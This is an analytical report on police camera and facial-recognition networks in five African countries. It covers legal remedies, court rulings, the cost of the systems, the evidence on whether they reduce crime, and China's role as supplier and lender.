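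Uganda's data protection law lets people claim compensation in court, and a separate 2019 human rights law lets judges hold officials personally liable. Personal liability could matter more to an individual officer than a fine paid by the treasury. Victims in Senegal can complain to the commission or sue the state. Rwanda's law also allows complaints to the supervising authority, but people there take a risk when they accuse the police of anything. Mozambique has no data regulator to complain to, but its constitution makes the state liable for harm caused by officials' unlawful acts, and anyone can petition the Ombudsman.

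Two common data rights offer limited help after a false match. The right to correct personal data helps when a record is wrong, but the suspect's photograph on the watchlist may be accurate and the mistake may lie in the comparison. The victim needs a record that the match was false, so that the next officer doesn't repeat the mistake. The Kenyan, Ugandan and Rwandan laws also protect people from decisions made by software alone, but police can reply that an officer looked at both pictures before sending the patrol, even if the officer looked for only two seconds.

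Regional courts are another possible remedy. The court of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, condemned Senegal for its 2023 internet shutdowns, according to Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore*, and the government kept the internet on throughout 2025. People can go to that court without first losing in their national courts. It has not ruled on Senegal's cameras, and a secret camera search would be much harder to prove than a shutdown. In 2016, Rwanda's government withdrew its permission for individuals to sue it at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights.

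### Kenya's Huduma Namba rulings

Kenya's courts have twice stopped the government from introducing a national data system as planned. The Huduma Namba ("service number" in Swahili) was to give every resident one number for all public services, backed by a central database of photographs and fingerprints. Parliament authorised it in 2018 through a few lines in a bill that amended many unrelated laws. In spring 2019 the government registered more than 35 million people.

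The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members have long struggled to get identity papers, challenged the scheme together with two human rights bodies. They objected that it would shut out people without documents and put everyone's data at risk. On 30 January 2020 three High Court judges struck down the power to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes, because it was intrusive and the government had not shown that it was necessary. They accepted the collection of photographs and fingerprints. But they allowed the scheme to continue only once the government had put adequate rules in place, because the general Data Protection Act that parliament had passed two months earlier was not enough for a system of this size.

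The government issued regulations and began to distribute cards in November 2020. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that brings constitutional cases, went back to court. On 14 October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the rollout because the government had not first carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to people's privacy and how to reduce them. The 2019 act requires such an assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The government pointed out that it had collected the data before the act came into force. Ngaah applied the act anyway, reasoning that the constitutional right to privacy predated the scheme.

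Kenya replaced the Huduma Namba with the Maisha Namba, which has raised the same questions about who governs the data and who can see it, according to an account of a discussion published by the Edgelands Institute. The High Court also suspended the Maisha Namba rollout in December 2023, but lifted the order two months later. In May 2025 another judge ordered Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, to delete the face and iris images it had collected from Kenyans, relying on the lack of an impact assessment.

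Both Huduma Namba judgments bear on the plan for cameras in six cities, although neither mentions street cameras. The plan would connect the cameras to the identity register. Kenyans gave their photographs to that register to get identity cards, so letting police use them to search for people in a crowd would be a new use of sensitive data about nearly every adult. By Ngaah's reasoning, the government should assess the risks before connecting the two. Opponents could also cite the 2020 judgment, in which the judges would not let the state record where people live without showing a need. A log of face matches reveals much more than a home address.

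The argument is weaker for the system the police already have, because the Huduma Namba was a scheme for public services, while the police can claim the national security exemption for their cameras. No Kenyan court seems to have decided whether that exemption covers a camera network that films everybody. A case on the six-city plan could settle the question. Opponents would do better to bring one before the government signs a contract, since judges are more reluctant to dismantle a system that the public has paid for.

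### The Mozambican ruling on telecommunications

In Mozambique, three mobile operators blocked internet access during the election protests in late 2024. CDD and other groups sued them and won in early December. A year later the government approved Decree 48/2025, which gave the communications regulator powers to monitor traffic, collect user data and suspend services. Techpoint Africa's *Mozambique's top court blocks internet shutdown powers the government wrote into law* treats the decree as the government's response to the ruling. The communications minister, Américo Muchanga, told parliament that the rules were aimed at cybercrime and would not restrict internet use, allAfrica reported.

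Ordinary citizens can't easily bring a decree before the Constitutional Council, the country's highest court on constitutional questions. CDD therefore petitioned the Ombudsman on 29 January, arguing that the decree set up mass surveillance without effective oversight by judges (CDD 2026). The Ombudsman agreed with the substance of the petition and referred the decree to the council on 17 February.

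Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down the main surveillance and shutdown powers in July. EU SEE's *Constitutional Council Strikes Down Key Telecommunications Surveillance and Shutdown Provisions*, an alert from a project that monitors conditions for civil society, dates the judgment to 29 July. CPJ's *Mozambique court nullifies decree allowing government to shut down internet* (2026) gives 31 July, which may be the day the council published it. The regulator lost the power to monitor traffic, demand information from operators, intervene in their networks with its own equipment, and take "any other measures". EU SEE cites a newspaper's count of 18 invalid elements.

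The council reasoned that the decree substantially restricted freedom of expression, privacy and the secrecy of communications, and that only parliament may impose such restrictions. It did not rule that monitoring or shutdowns are always unlawful. Frelimo has a large majority in parliament, so the government could probably pass the same powers as a law.

CPJ reports that, under the decree, the regulator could suspend services on a mere presumption of fraud but needed a court order to interrupt them because of a danger to state security or public order. The court-order requirement makes the decree look a little less extreme than some critics suggested. The criticism of the monitoring powers is harder to answer, because those powers could expose every user's data, not just a suspect's.

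The judgment concerns one decree, so it does not directly cover the cameras in Maputo and Matola, but its principle is not limited to telephones. If the government needs an act of parliament to collect people's communications data, it presumably needs one to record and analyse their faces, since the constitution protects privacy in both cases. The government does not seem to have published any law or decree that authorises the 450 cameras. This weakens the legal case for the cameras but also makes them harder to challenge, because the council reviews laws and decrees rather than purchases. Opponents would probably have to go to an administrative court. A challenge would be easier if the government regulated the cameras by decree.

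### Whether any of the five has an adequate framework

Wakabi told CIVICUS that none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that can balance security against human rights. Biometric Update reported that almost all of them lack dedicated laws on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. Both can be true, since a country could have a camera law that is too weak to strike that balance.

Wakabi's claim is right about these five countries if "adequate" means that a police officer who searches for a protester's face must follow a public rule and answer to someone outside the police. None of the five can show that this is the case today. However, they are not equally bad, and people do have some protection.

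Kenya comes closest to adequate legal protection. It has a strong privacy right, a data protection law that treats faces as sensitive data, and judges who have enforced both against the government. Its weakness is the exemption for the police. Senegal has good rules for police files, but the government doesn't seem to have applied them to the cameras. Uganda has reasonable rights on paper, but its regulator is part of a government technology agency. Rwanda's law is modern, but it only works if people dare to use it. Mozambique has no data protection law, though its Constitutional Council has ruled more firmly on state surveillance than any court in Uganda or Rwanda seems to have done.

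Senegal also scores well above Mozambique on a broader index. Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights group, gave Senegal 38 points out of 60 for 2025 and Mozambique 24, Global Voices reported. The index covers 12 subjects, including child safety online and internet access, so it is only a rough guide to the law on cameras.

The researchers also found that none of the 11 governments had assessed the human rights risks before starting its project, according to CMS. The governments could have done so without any new law. Kenya bought its cameras five years before its data protection act required such assessments. Senegal's new government did not have that excuse when it extended its network in 2024, because it knew the risks from its own supporters' experience.

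### The recommendations and what has changed

The report's main recommendation is that each country pass a law specifically on cameras in public places. According to Biometric Update's summary, the law should define what police may use the cameras for, limit how long technology providers keep the data, and require a judge's authorisation for certain kinds of monitoring. The report also recommends independent oversight, open procurement, an easy way for people to seek redress, and contracts that limit the transfer of data abroad. Wakabi also called for restrictions on facial recognition and independent human rights assessments before a government introduces a new system. He wants exporting countries and donors to control the technology's sale and financing more strictly.

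The call for a judge's authorisation needs more detail. Police cannot seek approval for every pedestrian a camera records, but a judge could approve a watchlist, a search of the identity register for one face, or a request to trace one person through a month of footage. These searches would reveal the most about a government critic, and police would make few enough of them for courts to handle. An exception for emergencies, with a judge's review afterwards, would cover a kidnapping in progress.

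Storage limits, such as deletion after two weeks unless police need the footage for a case, are simpler and may do more good. The limit has to bind the police as well as the supplier. But deletion could also destroy footage that victims of police violence need, so a good law would let them or their lawyers ask for it to be kept.

Jili doubts that new laws will necessarily help. According to CMS, he warned that governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance and criminalise ordinary citizens. The Kenyan regulations that count police work as national security support his warning, as does Mozambique's decree, in which the government wrote down its powers after a defeat in court. But publishing those powers also gave CDD a text to challenge, which it would not have had if the practice had stayed secret. A camera law that protected the police from lawsuits could be worse than none,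 but one that required court authorisation and short storage periods would be a clear improvement in all five countries.

By early December 2026 none of the five governments appeared to have introduced a dedicated camera law. Mozambique has moved furthest on data protection generally. Its technology regulator opened a public consultation on a data protection bill in September 2025 and discussed it with the Council of Europe a month later, PLMJ reported. In August 2026 officials were preparing to send the bill to parliament. It was still a proposal on 3 December, when a senior communications ministry official listed it among the government's initiatives alongside an AI strategy for 2027 to 2031, according to allAfrica. Parliament passed a cybersecurity law in April. LEX Africa's *The intro of the Nat Cybersecurity System* (2026) describes the law's purpose as protecting networks, information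 systems and critical infrastructure. The law may help protect camera systems from hackers, but it does not limit the officials who run them.

Kenya developed a national AI strategy in 2025, but a wrongly arrested person cannot rely on a strategy in court. Murkomen promised privacy protections for the six-city cameras, but no bill or impact assessment is yet known to have been published. The most visible scrutiny of procurement in 2026 took place in Uganda, where MPs questioned the cost and legality of the Russian number plate contract five years after the government signed it.

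## Costs, camera numbers and effect on crime compared

The five governments' spending on cameras is hard to compare because each bought a different mix of equipment, and full prices are public only for Kenya and Uganda. An empty cell in the table below means that no reliable figure seems to exist.

| Country | Start | Main suppliers | Lender | Cameras | Cost | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
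| Kenya | 2014 | Huawei, through Safaricom | None (Safaricom sold on credit) | 1,800 ordered | US$166 million before tax | Good on price, from an inquiry by MPs; no recent count of working cameras |
| Uganda | 2018 | Huawei | Standard Chartered | 5,552 planned | US$126 million | Good on price, from parliament; working cameras counted only in Kampala in 2019 |
| Rwanda | 2019 | Uniview, AOS, Vitronic | | 849 | | Weak; the camera number probably comes from plans |
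| Senegal | 2019 | Huawei | China Eximbank | Nearly 500 | | Good on the loan; one academic's count of cameras |
| Mozambique | 2014 | ZTE | China Eximbank | 450 | | Fair on the loan; newspaper reports on the cameras, which may not work |

China Eximbank was the lender for Mozambique, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $149.4 million loan for National Command Information Network Project*. The loan covered both the 450 cameras and the Casa Militar's interception centre, so they were one purchase. AidData found neither the terms of the loan nor any confirmation that ZTE finished the work.

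Ozibo lists the IDS report's count for Rwanda as 849 cameras. That equals the 349 street cameras the government proposed for Kigali in 2018 plus the 500 road safety systems in the 2020 agreement. If the researchers added those two numbers, they counted planned and ordered cameras, more than half of them for catching traffic offenders.

### What the institute's country figures contain

Ozibo's list also gives the institute's cost figures for the other four countries. Each is close to the value of a known contract or loan, but none is the price of the cameras alone.

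The US$167 million for Senegal is almost certainly the whole Eximbank loan of February 2018. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* gives the amount in yuan, which converts to US$167 million at that week's exchange rate of about 6.3 yuan to the dollar. The loan also paid for the rest of Smart Senegal.

The US$189 million for Uganda seems to include money that the police had asked for but not yet received. The first two phases had a budget of US$126.2 million. In March 2025 a police official, Aggrey Wunyi, told lawmakers that the third phase would need another US$62 million (Parliament of Uganda, 2025). The two amounts total US$188.2 million.

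The US$147 million for Mozambique may be the Eximbank loan, which is within 2% of that figure. It may instead be the sum of the US$140 million that @Verdade reported for the interception system and a South Korean donation of about US$7 million. According to Club of Mozambique, the donation paid for smart traffic cameras in Maputo as part of a road safety project, so the capital got such cameras even though the city's own 2016 plan had failed. Either way, interception equipment probably took up most of the US$147 million, although the IDS report set out to exclude interception.

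Kenya's US$219 million is probably the 2014 contract with tax, which included thousands of police radios.

The institute's four figures add up to US$722 million. At Kenya's price per camera, the highest available, the networks in Senegal and Mozambique would have cost US$46 million and US$41 million. Adding Uganda's US$126 million and Kenya's US$166 million before tax gives US$379 million, about half the institute's sum, even with the Kenyan radios included. But the institute's figures seem to leave out the US$118 million that BOAD approved for Senegal's police, Kenya's facial recognition software and everything in Rwanda. The institute's US$2 billion for all 11 countries may therefore be about right, but saying "at least" US$2 billion is harder to defend, because some of the money bought other things.

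### Cost per camera and per inhabitant

Dividing cost by the number of cameras gives a misleading comparison of the programmes. Uganda's US$126 million comes to about US$39,000 for each of the 3,200 cameras planned for greater Kampala, but the budget covered the whole country, and divided by all 5,552 planned cameras it comes to US$23,000 each. Kenya's US$219 million divided by 1,800 cameras is US$122,000 each, or US$92,000 before tax. Senegal's US$85 million divided by 500 cameras is US$170,000 each, but that loan paid for a government network and a data centre, so the figure is not a real cost per camera.

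The institute's own figures produce even stranger results.

| Country | Institute's cost | Institute's camera count | Per camera | Per inhabitant | What the money probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | US$219 million | 2,000 | US$110,000 | about US$4 | Cameras, police radios and tax |
| Uganda | US$189 million | 5,000 | US$38,000 | about US$4 | Two phases of cameras and a planned third |
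| Senegal | US$167 million | 500 | US$334,000 | about US$9 | Cameras, undersea cable, schools and wifi |
| Mozambique | US$147 million | 450 | US$327,000 | about US$4 | Cameras and an interception centre |

On the same list, Egypt paid less than US$10,000 per camera, and Senegal paid more than 30 times as much. The price of a camera alone would not differ that much between the two countries, so most of the difference must come from what else each package included. Rwanda's budget request of US$17,000 per camera may be closest to the real price of installing a street camera, though the final price could have been higher.

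These figures also count broken cameras the same as working ones. In late 2019, police in Kampala had installed 2,547 cameras but only 1,565 were online, so the cost per working camera was about 60% higher than the cost per installed camera. The cost per year that a camera works would be a better measure, but none of the five governments has published the maintenance records needed to calculate it.

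The cost per inhabitant uses populations of about 56 million in Kenya, 46 million in Uganda, 34 million in Mozambique and 18 million in Senegal. It roughly measures the size of each country's commitment but doesn't account for differences in income. Average income in Mozambique is about a third of Kenya's, so US$4 per person is about three times as large a share of average income there as in Kenya.

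National averages also don't show which residents live near the cameras. Taxpayers across Kenya paid for a network in Nairobi and Mombasa. The two cities had 5.6 million people at the 2019 census, so the contract cost about US$30 per resident before tax. The network gave Nairobi about 34 cameras per 100,000 people. Maputo and Matola have about 21 per 100,000, based on the 2017 census, if all 450 cameras are still in place.

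### "No effect found" and "no one measured"

According to Ozibo, the IDS report found "little evidence that the expansion of digital surveillance reduces overall crime". Court records showed few prosecutions that relied on footage, and no fall in terrorism or serious crime that the researchers could attribute to the cameras.

The finding is weak evidence that the cameras don't work, because hardly anyone had looked for an effect on crime. Roberts also said that the researchers had not seen any of the 11 governments try to measure whether the cameras worked. The comparison of Kampala with Jinja is the only controlled study known from the five countries, and its comparison area may have had cameras too.

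City crime statistics cannot show whether the cameras reduce crime. If a tenth of a city's crime happens within view of a camera, and the cameras prevent 13% of it, crime in the whole city falls by 1.3%. Recorded crime in Kenya rose by about 4% in 2015 alone, so nobody reading the police reports would notice a drop that small.

Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019) reports that police predicted the system would slash violent crime, and that Huawei claimed a 46% fall in the parts of Kenya it covered. Effects that large across a city should appear even in poor statistics, so the lack of evidence counts against the sellers' claims and the politicians' promises. A small benefit is still possible.

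The search of court records is a better test of whether cameras help detectives. Ugandan police said they had used footage to investigate 6,688 cases fully in about six years. If many of those cases had ended in conviction, there should be evidence of it in the court records. Footage can also help without appearing in court, for example when a suspect confesses after seeing it, so a small number of prosecutions does not mean the footage was useless. But governments could defend their systems by counting the convictions themselves, and none of the five seems to have done so.

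The effect of cameras on terrorism is even harder to test, because major attacks are so rare that a few years without one in Nairobi or Dakar could be luck. A review of particular attacks and foiled plots could establish whether cameras helped, but the police would have to give reviewers access to their files.

Officials and critics have both relied on simple comparisons over time. In April 2019 Obiga Kania, the junior interior minister, told Uganda's parliament that reported petty crime in Kampala had fallen, according to Watchdog Uganda. Only 1,310 cameras were working then, and people may have reported fewer thefts.

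Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, quotes a similar comparison from Pakistan with the opposite result. Huawei had projected a 15% fall in violent crime in Islamabad, but after a dip in 2016, crime was up 33% by the end of 2018. The 33% figure comes from the Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by Falun Gong followers that strongly opposes the Chinese government. Even if the figure is accurate, it has the same flaw as Huawei's 46%, because nobody knows how crime would have changed without the cameras.

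Poor implementation may have kept some systems from working properly. Jili's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (DFRLab, 2023) describes one such case, drawing on a 2017 report by Kenya's auditor general. Two years before Safaricom's contract, the government hired another Chinese company, Nanjing Les, to install cameras in central Nairobi for about 464 million shillings (roughly US$5.5 million at the time). The company finished in April 2014, ten months late, and most of the cameras stopped working within months. Officials who travelled to China to learn how to run the system spent the visit inspecting equipment instead. The police could not operate the control room, whose manual was in Chinese.

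### Cameras and crime elsewhere

Research in other countries gives a better idea of what working cameras can achieve. In 2019 the criminologists Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas combined 76 evaluations from four decades, mostly British and American. Each compared crime before and after in a place with cameras and a similar place without them. The measure of success was

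(crime before with cameras × crime after without) ÷ (crime after with cameras × crime before without).

If crimes fall from 100 to 90 where there are cameras and rise from 100 to 103 where there are none, the result is (100 × 103) ÷ (90 × 100), or 1.14. A result above 1 means crime fell in the area with cameras relative to the area without them. Here the area with cameras had 90 crimes instead of an expected 103, about 13% fewer, which is also the average reduction Piza and his colleagues found.

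Results varied widely by location and type of crime. Crime fell by 37% in car parks and 12% in residential areas, but the change in town centres was not statistically significant. Drug offences and thefts fell, while violent crime did not change significantly. Schemes worked better when operators actively watched the screens and when the cameras came with other measures, such as better lighting or more patrols.

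Uganda ordered its cameras after an assassination and Kenya after a massacre, and most of their cameras stand on main roads and in city centres. The international evidence that cameras reduce crime is weakest for such crimes and in such places.

Two studies from South America come closer to African conditions. Ignacio Munyo and Martín Rossi found that crime fell by about 20% in the parts of Montevideo where police monitored cameras, compared with the rest of the city. In Medellín, Santiago Gómez, Daniel Mejía and Santiago Tobón studied hundreds of new cameras whose placement was close to random. Reported crime near the cameras fell by roughly a fifth, with no sign that it moved to nearby streets. Arrests fell too, which suggests that the cameras deterred offenders more than they helped police catch them.

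Cameras do displace crime in some places. Mikael Priks used the staggered installation of cameras in Stockholm's underground to measure their effect. Crime fell by about 25% at central stations, but some of it moved to the surrounding area. The cameras had no effect at stations outside the centre.

Cameras can also help solve crimes they fail to prevent. Matthew Ashby examined about 251,000 offences on Britain's railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29% of all cases. But railway stations are small, well lit and full of cameras, and the British Transport Police has staff who know how to retrieve recordings. Cameras will help less often in Matola when detectives cannot get the footage.

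There is much less evidence on facial recognition itself. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities in 2024 and linked police use of the software to lower rates of serious violence. The result is encouraging, but police departments that buy new software often change other things at the same time. Police in those cities also mostly used facial recognition to search a database for one suspect's picture, not to watch everyone in a street.

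### What a sound test would need

Kenya's plan for six cities is the best opportunity to test properly whether cameras reduce crime, because the government has not yet put up the cameras and may install them in stages. Researchers could list 200 junctions where police want cameras, choose 100 at random to get them first, and compare crime at the two groups of junctions until the rest get theirs. Random choice matters because police would otherwise start with the worst places, where crime often falls anyway.

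If each junction has 20 reported crimes a year, the group without cameras would have about 2,000. A 13% reduction would mean 1,740 in the group with cameras, a difference of 260. If crimes happened independently of one another, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 60, the square root of the sum of the two totals. Real crimes cluster, which could double that to 120. The effect would then barely be detectable after one year, so the test should run for at least two.

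Researchers cannot judge the effect of cameras from reported crime alone. Cameras can increase the number of crimes police record because officers see more of them, which could make a useful system look harmful. Researchers could avoid this problem by surveying residents about whether they had been robbed and using hospital records of injuries. They would also need to count crime a few streets away, in case thieves move there, and log how many hours each camera worked and whether anyone was watching.

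Police could test facial recognition separately by switching on the matching software at only half of the junctions with cameras. The evaluators would record every alert, whether it was correct, and what officers did next. These records would also provide the first local figures on false matches.

A third group of junctions could get street lights instead. In a randomised experiment in New York's public housing, Aaron Chalfin and colleagues found that bright temporary lighting cut serious outdoor crime at night by about 36%. If lights in Nakuru or Eldoret reduced crime as much as cameras did, the government would struggle to argue that filming everyone was necessary.

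Someone other than the police and the supplier should run the test and publish its design beforehand. The test would cost a small fraction of the 22 billion to 25 billion shillings that Murkomen expects to spend.

### China's part

Writers disagree about China's role mainly over whose idea these systems were. Some see them as an export of authoritarianism, in which China sells the equipment it uses to watch its own citizens and the buyers learn to govern the same way. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, describes this concern and connects it with Huawei, ZTE, Dahua and Hikvision.

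ADF goes further, presenting the IDS research as showing that governments use Chinese systems mainly to monitor activists and stifle opposition instead of reducing crime. "Mainly" doesn't fit Rwanda, where most of the known equipment catches speeding drivers, and is hard to support in Kenya. ADF's emphasis calls for some caution because its publisher, US Africa Command, is part of a military that competes with China for influence in Africa, but the remarks by Roberts and Jili that it quotes from Jeune Afrique are still useful.

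Gagliardone, who studies media and technology in Africa, argues that researchers have little proof that China tries to impose a model. He says Chinese lenders mostly funded what African governments asked for. Almost half of the US$6.8 billion in Chinese communications loans to Africa between 2000 and 2016 went to one country, Ethiopia, which does not fit a plan for the whole continent. China lent to democracies such as Ghana as well as to authoritarian states. Gagliardone also thinks the Chinese system is too complex to copy, because it depends on laws, officials and habits that do not come with the cameras.

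He points out that Chinese officials avoid presenting their country as a model, which Huawei and ZTE contradict by advertising it as one. One ZTE presentation used the Chinese city of Yinchuan to show what its system could do. The Ugandan officials' visit to Algiers in 2017, at Huawei's invitation, spread a way of using surveillance from one African government to another rather than from China.

Gagliardone described Ethiopia as opening up under Abiy Ahmed and took this as a sign that Chinese money had not made the country more repressive. But war broke out in the Tigray region a month before he published, and the government cut off communications there and arrested journalists. Ethiopia can no longer serve as evidence that the loans were harmless, though this doesn't show that China caused the repression. Gagliardone also warned that Chinese loans strengthen governments at the expense of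 companies and civil society, whatever the lender intends.

In the DFRLab paper, Jili also argues that officials in Kenya, Uganda and South Africa sought out the technology to deal with terrorism, crime and poor infrastructure. American warnings about Huawei fail, in his view, because they do nothing to meet those needs. He found no evidence from the three countries that Hikvision and the Chinese state had worked together to steal data, though he thinks the risk deserves attention.

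But Jili also holds companies partly responsible when they sell surveillance equipment where safeguards are weak. Adam Lane of Huawei Kenya said that the company installs and maintains the technology at the request of the police, who decide how to use it within the law. Jili calls this "reductive, if not completely misleading". Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* counts 16 African governments that use Huawei's surveillance technology in their daily work, and its subtitle includes the phrase "leasing of African sovereignty". The failed control room in Nairobi partly supports that description, since the police could not run their own system without the contractor.

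Marina Rudyak, who studies Chinese foreign policy at Heidelberg University, told Jeune Afrique that China's government presents the systems as "instruments of stability, security and development". The government says it lends without political conditions and leaves domestic policy to its partners. Rudyak added that, in Beijing's view, stability depends on controlling public space and on the absence of dissent. Other governments can find this view attractive without pressure from Beijing.

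The best statistical evidence partly supports both sides. Gagliardone cites a survey by Steven Feldstein, an American scholar of digital repression, which found that both democracies and autocracies were buying AI surveillance. But in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than others to import it from China, especially in years of unrest. American exports did not follow this pattern. Rulers who fear protests therefore seem to seek out Chinese technology, and a responsible seller should worry about that demand.

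Cheap finance also makes it harder to tell whether supply or demand led to a purchase. According to CSIS, Chinese companies' prices are often 30% to 40% below Western ones, partly because of state subsidies. This is difficult to check in Kenya or Mozambique, where the winning company had no competitor. The value of a cheap loan is easier to estimate. If Senegal pays 2% over 20 years, as AidData assumes, the present value of its repayments is only about 54% of the sum borrowed for a government that would otherwise borrow at Uganda's 8%. On a loan of US$167 million, that is a saving of roughly US$77 million. Senegal may have wanted cameras anyway, but a discount of that size makes buying a lot of other Huawei equipment more attractive too.

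China's role also varies among the five countries. China's Eximbank lent for the systems in Senegal and Mozambique, but Uganda borrowed from a British bank and Kenya bought on credit from its own phone company. Senegal's new government later expanded its Huawei system with West African funding. The equipment already in police control rooms probably influenced that expansion more than Beijing did.

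Companies and agencies from other countries supplied parts of the same systems. South Korea's aid agency gave Maputo its traffic cameras, and a Korean affiliate worked on those in Kigali. A Russian company is putting tracking chips on Ugandan number plates. Kenya's face-matching software appears to be Japanese, and Rwanda's speed cameras are German. Ozibo lists Israel and the United States as each supplying camera systems to one of the 11 countries. Israel's larger role in the five countries seems to be supplying spyware, such as the Pegasus software found on Carine Kanimba's phone.

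According to Gagliardone, the US National Security Agency trained Ethiopia's intelligence officers, European firms sold the government spyware, and Chinese companies built the network. Because the government could buy from so many suppliers, banning Chinese cameras would not have stopped its surveillance, though it might have had to pay more.

Feldstein doubts that most African governments could use these systems for mass repression. CSIS quotes his view that such surveillance needs many skilled people and that most of the governments lack the institutions and money to rely on it. The idle cameras in Maputo and the unconnected ones in Kampala support this view. But software keeps reducing the number of people needed to search footage, and police can seriously harm a few dozen activists without being able to watch the whole population.
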